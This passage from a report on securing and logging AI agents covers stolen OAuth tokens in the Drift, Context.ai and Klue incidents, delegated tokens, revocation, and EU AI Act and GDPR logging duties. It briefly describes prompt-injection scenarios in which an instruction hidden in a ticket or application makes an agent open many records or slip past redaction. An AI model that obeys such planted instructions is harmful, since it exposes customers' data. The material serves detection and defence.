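Salesforce also disabled Salesloft's other apps on 28 August, although Salesloft had found no malicious activity in them. It restored them on 7 September but kept Drift disabled. For those ten days, customers couldn't exchange data between Salesloft and Salesforce. Companies are more likely to revoke access quickly if they have planned how to work without it.

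### Who opened the order?

In Salesforce's logs, the attackers' requests appeared under the same connection account as Drift's normal requests, so investigators could tell from the account name which credential had been used, but not who was using it. Other fields, including the source address and the connecting program's self-reported name, were more useful. Salesloft told companies whose software connects to Drift to suspect any successful login with a Drift token from outside Drift's published addresses.

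A similar problem arises without any theft. The customer database can record the refund agent's lookup of order A-1093 differently depending on which credential the agent uses. The log lines below are invented, because each service has its own format.

With a shared service account, the line is the one from the earlier trace example:

```
10:42:07  account=support-agent  action=read  record=order/A-1093  request=req-7731
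```

This shows that an agent was involved but not which employee gave the instruction. The account also needs enough permissions for everyone who might use it, so a junior employee may be able to use the agent to open records they can't open directly.

If the agent uses the employee's own token, the log might contain this instead:

```
10:42:07  account=j.moreau  action=read  record=order/A-1093  request=req-7731
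```

The agent can now open only what Moreau can open, but the log line looks as if Moreau had opened the order in a browser. If an instruction hidden in ticket 4817 led the agent to open fifty orders, the log would show Moreau opening them. Some services also record the app to which they issued the token. This helps distinguish the agent from Moreau if the agent has its own app registration, but not if it copied a token from Moreau's browser.

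A delegated token names both the employee and the agent:

```
10:42:07  account=j.moreau  actor=refund-helper  action=read  record=order/A-1093  request=req-7731
```

OAuth's token exchange standard defines a field for this, called `act`. The main contents of such a token could look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "j.moreau",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-helper" },
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "orders.read"
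}
```

The `sub` field at the top names the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` names the agent. The other fields limit the token to one service and one permission. The database can then allow only actions that both Moreau and the agent are allowed to take. If Moreau may delete orders but the agent may not, the database can refuse the agent's delete request without changing Moreau's permissions.

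| | Shared service account | Employee's own token | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log identifies | The shared account | The employee, and sometimes the app | The employee and the agent |
| Permissions | Everything any user of the agent might need | The employee's, within the token's scopes | Can be limited to what both may do |
| Effect of blocking the identity | Stops every agent on the account | May also stop the employee's own work | Can stop one agent or one employee's use of it |

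Delegated tokens are the best choice for the refund agent, but the database has to read the `act` field, apply rules to it and log it. MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization can supply the employee's identity, but a service still needs a reliable way to identify the agent.

The delegated token still wouldn't identify the customer who wrote the hidden instruction. It also wouldn't reveal a theft, because a request from an attacker who copied the token would be logged with the same two names. The database therefore also needs to log the source address and a token identifier, so that the company can check whether the request came from the agent's usual servers and find all other requests that used the same token.

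### Vercel and Context.ai in 2026

A confirmed case from April 2026 began much like the Drift attack. Context.ai offered a consumer product, AI Office Suite, whose agents could act in other applications on a user's behalf. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, signed up with a work account and granted AI Office Suite "Allow All" permissions in Google Workspace.

In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says the intruder probably took users' OAuth tokens and apparently used one to access Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel (2026), the intruder took over a Vercel employee's Google account and then the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems and read some customers' environment variables. Neither company explains exactly how access through a token led to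 control of the employee's accounts.

Like Drift, the AI product Context.ai stored tokens in its own cloud, and an attacker used a stolen one to get into another company. Drift's customers had generally approved the connection at the company level, and the attackers copied data directly through it. Vercel, by contrast, wasn't a customer of Context.ai, so a list of Vercel's suppliers would not have included the product. The stolen Google token didn't itself give access to Vercel's internal systems, but the attacker used it as a first step into them.

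Context.ai closed the affected cloud environment after the March intrusion, but it learned that tokens had probably been stolen only in April, when Vercel gave it information. Closing an app's servers doesn't cancel tokens that Google has issued. The app, Google or the customer has to revoke them.

The closest repeat of the Drift attack in 2026 was the breach of Klue, a market intelligence platform, which noticed unauthorised activity on 12 June. Attackers had breached the systems it used for integrations and reached customers' data in Salesforce and other sales services (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*). At least five cybersecurity companies confirmed that they were affected (Poireault, 2026, *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*). Salesforce disabled Klue's app on 17 June.

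SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the Drift and Klue attacks to a criminal group called ShinyHunters, along with an attack on Gainsight, which makes customer success management software. Google and Cloudflare used their own labels for the Drift attackers. The method doesn't depend on AI, but AI products add to the risk because they often ask for broad access to mail, files and customer records.

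### Finding and narrowing the grants

A company can't revoke a grant it doesn't know about. Its inventory should list each connected app, the person who approved it, its scopes, the account it uses and the date of its last request. The inventory has to cover Google Workspace, Slack and other services as well as Salesforce, or it will miss connections like Drift Email. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's Google app so administrators could search for it, and that search takes minutes if the inventory is current.

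The Vercel case also shows why employees shouldn't be able to approve every app themselves. An administrator can let staff connect apps that only need a name and email address, and require a review for those that request permission to read mail or files. The review shouldn't rely on the supplier's answers to a questionnaire. Zscaler was another Drift customer, and its security chief, Curry, told CyberScoop that Drift had passed Zscaler's questionnaire.

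Narrow scopes limit the damage if a supplier loses a token. A chatbot that only passes on new enquiries may need to create records but not read old ones. The refund company's chatbot needs to look up orders one at a time, not export them in bulk. Some services offer only broad scopes, in which case the company can give the app its own account with few permissions. Cloudflare advises against connecting suppliers through administrator accounts.

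### Making a copied token useless elsewhere

Okta also used Drift, and attackers tried to access its Salesforce account with a stolen Drift token. They failed because Okta accepted the token only from approved network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this restriction the most important control in preventing the breach. Okta sells identity software and has a commercial interest in this account, but the account is plausible because the failed attempts matched the indicators that Google published.

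The list of approved IP addresses has to be precise. Drift ran on Amazon's cloud, and so did the computer the attackers first used to log in to Cloudflare's account. A rule that allowed all Amazon addresses would have allowed logins from that computer. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), the suppliers of Drift and Gainsight had both published their address ranges before the attacks, and Salesforce lets customers restrict connected apps by address.

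An attacker who sends requests from the supplier's own servers can get past even a precise list. Okta therefore also recommends binding each token to the program that received it. The program can prove its identity with a certificate when it connects (mutual TLS), or use a private key to sign a short proof for each request (DPoP, a newer OAuth extension). The service refuses a stolen token if the thief can't produce the proof. This doesn't help if the thief also copies the private keys, so the supplier has to store them separately from the tokens.

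### Noticing the theft before the export

The attackers exported Cloudflare's data in less than four minutes, so an alert on the export would have arrived too late for a person to stop it. They had first logged in four and a half days earlier. Alerts on that login from an unfamiliar address, on their counts of whole categories of records or on their check of Salesforce's request limits would have left more time to respond.

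Alerts based only on volume can miss this preparation. A query that counts every support case returns a single number, and Cloudflare believes the attackers checked the request limits to stay below them. A more useful rule compares each app with its own past behaviour. If the refund company's chatbot has only looked up single orders, its first bulk job should trigger an alert, and the database could hold the job until someone approves it. An app that exports data every night needs a different rule, perhaps based on record types and destination.

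These rules need the service's logs within minutes. Okta requires its suppliers to let customers' software fetch logs and to include enough context with each event. Cloudflare admits that logs of one supplier's access to another can be hard to obtain, but insists that security teams need them. In July 2026, SC Media reported that Microsoft had added near-real-time detection and permission analysis for connected apps to one of its security products.

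### Revoking access in minutes

When a supplier reports a breach, the company should revoke the app's refresh tokens and any active access tokens, then disable the account the app uses. Revoking only the access token achieves little if the attackers also have the refresh token, because they can use it to get a new one. They may need the app's secret to do this, but an intruder in the supplier's systems could have found that too. Some services accept a revoked access token until it expires, so the company should check the log for further successful requests.

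It's worth preparing a second way to do this. From 18 to 24 August 2026, a fault stopped some Salesforce customers from loading the page for managing connected apps. An administrator who had planned to use that page in a response would have needed another route, such as disabling the app's user account or calling Salesforce.

Revoking access doesn't recover what the attackers have already copied. If they exported the refund company's support tickets, the company would have to search the tickets for passwords and keys, replace its own and warn customers to replace theirs. Cloudflare notified its affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the export, and any password in the stolen tickets could have been useful to the attackers until its owner changed it. Removing secrets from tickets as they arrive leaves less for an attacker to find and shortens the cleanup.

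## EU logging duties and the limits set by privacy law

After the Drift attack, Cloudflare could work out what it had lost because the surviving logs contained the text of many queries. A company that wants equally good evidence about its agents has to record prompts, which contain whatever employees and customers type. In the European Union, the AI Act will require logs for some AI systems from December 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits what a company may record about people and how long it may keep those records.

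### What the AI Act requires

The Act's logging duties cover "high-risk" systems. They apply to the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor how it works in practice. The article lists required fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features (European Commission, *Article 12*). For other high-risk systems, it doesn't specify whether the log must include prompts.

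Article 19 requires providers to keep any of these logs that they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, but allows for exceptions in other EU or national law, particularly data protection law. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

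The words "under its control" matter when a supplier runs the agent. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A company using ChatGPT for high-risk work should save its own copies of OpenAI's logs because the originals expire well before six months.

Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions, which would include job applicants. A provision in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets countries keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff, such as a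 prompt log.

### Which agents are covered

These duties do not apply to the refund agent because Annex III of the Act does not list settling refunds as a high-risk use. They do apply if the company's recruiters use the same software to rank job applicants, because the annex covers AI that filters applications or evaluates candidates.

A deployer that changes the purpose of a general office agent so that the agent becomes high-risk counts as its provider under Article 25. It would then have to make sure that the agent can record the right events, as well as keep the records. A company that builds a hiring workflow on such an agent is probably a provider. It is less clear whether a company becomes one when a single recruiter pastes in a few applications.

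The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks that don't materially influence a decision. An agent that only converts applications to a common format might qualify, but one that ranks people by suitability would not, because the exemption excludes profiling (the automated evaluation of personal characteristics). The European Commission has published draft guidelines on such classifications, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

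Monitoring can itself be a high-risk use. If the company used an AI system to score employees' performance from the refund agent's logs, that system would fall under Annex III even though the refund agent doesn't.

### New dates and an unfinished standard

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

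One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Under the Act, a system is presumed to comply if it follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal, which is useful because Article 12 is so general. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only a standard on quality management had appeared by then.

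Two logging standards are in preparation: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on how AI systems should log, and prEN 18229-1, a European one that connects logging to the Act. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on retention, log protection and privacy, but carries a warning that it may change without notice.

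VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, outlines the likely requirements. Under the drafts of December 2025, systems would log routine operation, automated checks and human interventions. Entries would include errors, times and, "where privacy permits", user IDs. The company would also decide who may read, write or delete logs, and would keep long term only those it needs for regulatory or legal purposes.

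*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require records of delegation and oversight, but the concern is reasonable for hiring. A log that records the agent's ranking but not the recruiter's review can't show whether a person made the decision.

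### What the GDPR adds

The GDPR covers information about any identifiable person, so it applies to the refund agent's log as well as the hiring agent's. These are the requirements that most affect a prompt log:

| Requirement | Consequence for a prompt log |
|---|---|
| Lawful basis | The company needs one of six legal grounds for recording the data |
| Purpose limitation | It can't collect logs for security and then freely use them to assess performance |
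| Data minimisation | It may record only what the stated purpose needs |
| Storage limitation | It must delete the data, or make it anonymous, when that purpose no longer needs it |
| Impact assessment | It must assess the risks beforehand if the logging is likely to put people's rights at high risk |
| Right of access | People can ask for a copy of their data, normally within a month |

Consent is rarely a suitable ground for logging employees, because staff can't easily refuse their employer. For the refund agent, the company would more likely rely on its legitimate interest in security, which it has to weigh against the interests of the people recorded in the log. For the hiring agent, it can also rely on a legal obligation once the AI Act's duties apply. That ground covers only what the Act requires, so it wouldn't justify keeping every prompt for six years, the default period for some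 of Anthropic's transcripts.

To store health information, the company needs a lawful basis and must also meet one of a short list of special conditions, such as needing the data for a legal claim. None of these conditions clearly covers storing an employee's passing remark about an illness in case something goes wrong.

An impact assessment will often be necessary. Guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, give systematic monitoring of employees' workstations and internet activity as an example of processing likely to need one.

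The GDPR favors smaller logs, but it also gives companies reasons to keep them. It requires appropriate security, and companies must report most breaches of personal data to a regulator within 72 hours of discovering them. Without a record of which orders an agent opened, a company may be unable to tell the regulator whose data was exposed.

### Government security advice is not a legal duty

The six agencies' guidance, "Careful adoption of agentic AI services", which NSA (2026) announced on 30 April, includes the recommendations described earlier on protecting logs and reviewing refused calls.

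This guidance is advisory, so an organisation doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it. None of the agencies behind it belongs to an EU country, and following their advice doesn't count as a legal obligation under the GDPR. An organisation can still cite the guidance in its impact assessment as evidence that a certain kind of log is useful for security.

The agencies' advice and the GDPR partly agree, because the agencies' warning about overlong logs is also a reason to choose carefully what to record.

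### Reading an employee's messages

In Bărbulescu v. Romania, the leading European case on workplace monitoring, a Romanian company recorded an engineer's messages in 2007 on a Yahoo Messenger account he had opened at its request to answer customers. The company had banned private use of its computers. It confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and fiancée, some about his health and sex life, and then dismissed him.

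The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. In 2017, the European Court of Human Rights ruled by eleven votes to six that those courts had failed to protect the engineer's right to private life. They hadn't established whether the company had told him beforehand that it might read the content of his messages, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method.

The Court listed questions that national courts should ask, including how far the monitoring went, what reasons the employer had for it and how the employer used the results. It said that reading the content of messages needs a stronger justification than monitoring their flow.

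The ruling concerned the European Convention on Human Rights, not the GDPR, and it doesn't prohibit monitoring. But it suggests that a policy against personal use of an agent doesn't entitle an employer to read every prompt. The company should tell staff that it records prompts, who can read them and under what circumstances. The notice required by the AI Act isn't enough, because it covers the high-risk system but not the log.

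### How long to keep a log

The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping logs, so companies look to national regulators. CNIL, the French data protection authority, recommended in 2021 that organisations generally keep logs of users' access and actions for six months to a year. It accepts longer periods if there is a good reason. Keeping a hiring agent's log for a year would therefore satisfy both this recommendation and the AI Act's minimum.

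Other regulators can be stricter. In 2024, Italy's data protection authority advised employers that they should normally keep the metadata of staff emails, such as sender, recipient and time, for no more than 21 days. An employer that wants to keep it longer has to show a particular need or go through the procedure in Italian labour law for tools that can monitor workers. That advice doesn't cover agents' logs, but it shows that a log can raise privacy concerns even if it leaves out the content.

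### A recruiter mentions an illness

Suppose a recruiter at the refund company tells the hiring agent, "Rank the applicants for the support job. I have chemotherapy this afternoon, so I'll invite the top five as they stand." The agent reads 60 applications and returns a ranking, and the recruiter invites the top five.

The company could divide the record like this:

| Data | What to keep | Who may read it | How long |
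|---|---|---|---|
| Times, tool calls, software versions, vacancy and applicant numbers | All of it | Security staff and the person who oversees the hiring system | 12 months |
| The recruiter's identity | A code, with the matching name stored separately | The same people see the code; a company lawyer can look up the name | 12 months |
| The ranking and what the recruiter did with it | All of it | The same people | 12 months |
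| The prompt and the agent's answer | A redacted, encrypted copy | One person from security and one from the legal department, together and for a recorded reason | Six months |
| The mention of chemotherapy | Nothing | Nobody | Removed before storage |
| The applications | A reference to the exact version that the agent read | People with access to the recruitment system | 12 months, in that system |

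The recruiter's manager can't read the log, because a manager could learn about the illness or use the log to judge the recruiter's work. Keeping the log for twelve months gives a rejected applicant time to complain. A company should choose a shorter period, but not less than six months, if its country's deadline for such claims is short.

Keeping the prompt for six months is also cautious. Article 12 may not require the company to record it, but Article 26 refers to the logs that the system automatically generates. If those logs include prompts, the company may have to keep them for at least six months. It is therefore better to remove the mention of the illness before the prompt is logged than to edit the log afterwards.

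The stored prompt would then read: "Rank the applicants for the support job. [Health information about the user], so I'll invite the top five as they stand." The event record would contain these lines:

```
11:20:07  user=u-58  tool=rank_applicants  vacancy=V-19  applicants=60  result=r-902
11:20:51  user=u-58  action=invite  result=r-902  selected=top-5  changes=none
```

An investigator can see that the recruiter accepted a ranking of 60 people within 44 seconds without changing it. The redaction hides the reason for the hurry, which might matter in deciding how to treat the recruiter, but it leaves the evidence of poor oversight visible.

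Redacting the applications in the same way would hinder an investigation much more. If an applicant explains a two-year gap as a period of illness and the agent ranks that person lower because of it, a filter that deletes every health term would delete the evidence of discrimination. A label such as "[health information about applicant 17]" would at least show that the agent had considered the applicant's health, but the investigator would still need the original application to check what the applicant wrote. The log should therefore refer to the exact version of the application in the recruitment system, which has to keep that version for as long as the log is kept.

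An attacker could also exploit redaction by hiding an instruction to the agent in a sentence about a medical condition. If the filter removed the whole sentence, it would remove the evidence of the prompt injection too.

Filters also miss some sensitive details, especially misspelled words and indirect remarks, so the company should still encrypt the redacted text. It also has to deal with the copy held by its supplier, Anthropic, whose transcripts are not redacted. The mention of chemotherapy would remain in that copy until the retention period ended.

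### Full content, metadata or encrypted content

| | Full content | Metadata only | Encrypted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an instruction hidden in an application | Possible | Not possible from the log | Possible once the keyholders agree |
| Searching old records for a newly discovered attack | Easy | Only if the attack left a pattern in the events | Requires opening many people's prompts |
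| Who can learn private details | Everyone with access to the log | Readers may infer some from times and actions | The keyholders |
| If someone steals the stored log | The thief can read everything | The thief learns who did what and when | The thief also needs the keys |

For encrypted content, the gateway can use a new key for each session and encrypt that key with a public key, which can't decrypt it. The matching private key stays in a separate system that opens only when both keyholders approve. An intruder who copied the log from the gateway couldn't read the old prompts, although malware inside the gateway could still copy new ones before the gateway encrypts them.

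The company's SIEM can't search encrypted text, so the gateway should check each prompt and tool result for signs of an attack before it is encrypted, and put the outcome of the check in the event record. The security team can then receive an alert about a suspicious application without reading what the recruiter wrote.

Encryption also helps with the conflict between deleting data and keeping tamper-evident logs. If a hash chain includes the prompt itself, the company can no longer verify that record after deleting the prompt at six months. The chain can instead include a hash of the encrypted prompt, and this hash stays in place when the company deletes the encrypted prompt and destroys the session's key. Destroying the key also makes any forgotten backup of the encrypted prompt unreadable.

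Logging encrypted content is the best choice for the hiring and refund agents, because both read text from strangers that an investigator may need to see. Metadata is enough for an agent that only searches the company's public help pages. Storing full content in an ordinary log is hard to justify except in a short test with invented data.

### When someone asks for a copy

The GDPR still covers encrypted data as long as the company can decrypt it. If the recruiter asks for a copy of their data, the company has to include their stored prompts, after removing anything whose disclosure would harm other people's rights. If applicant 17 asks, the company has to find every entry about that person, which is much easier if the events contain applicant numbers.

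People can also ask about the use of their data. In the Pankki S case, an employee of a Finnish bank who was also a customer wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his customer records. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of those look-ups, but not to the names of colleagues who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed the names to exercise his rights.

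By the same reasoning, the recruiter could ask when and why the keyholders opened the stored prompts. The company can answer only if it also logs each use of the private key.
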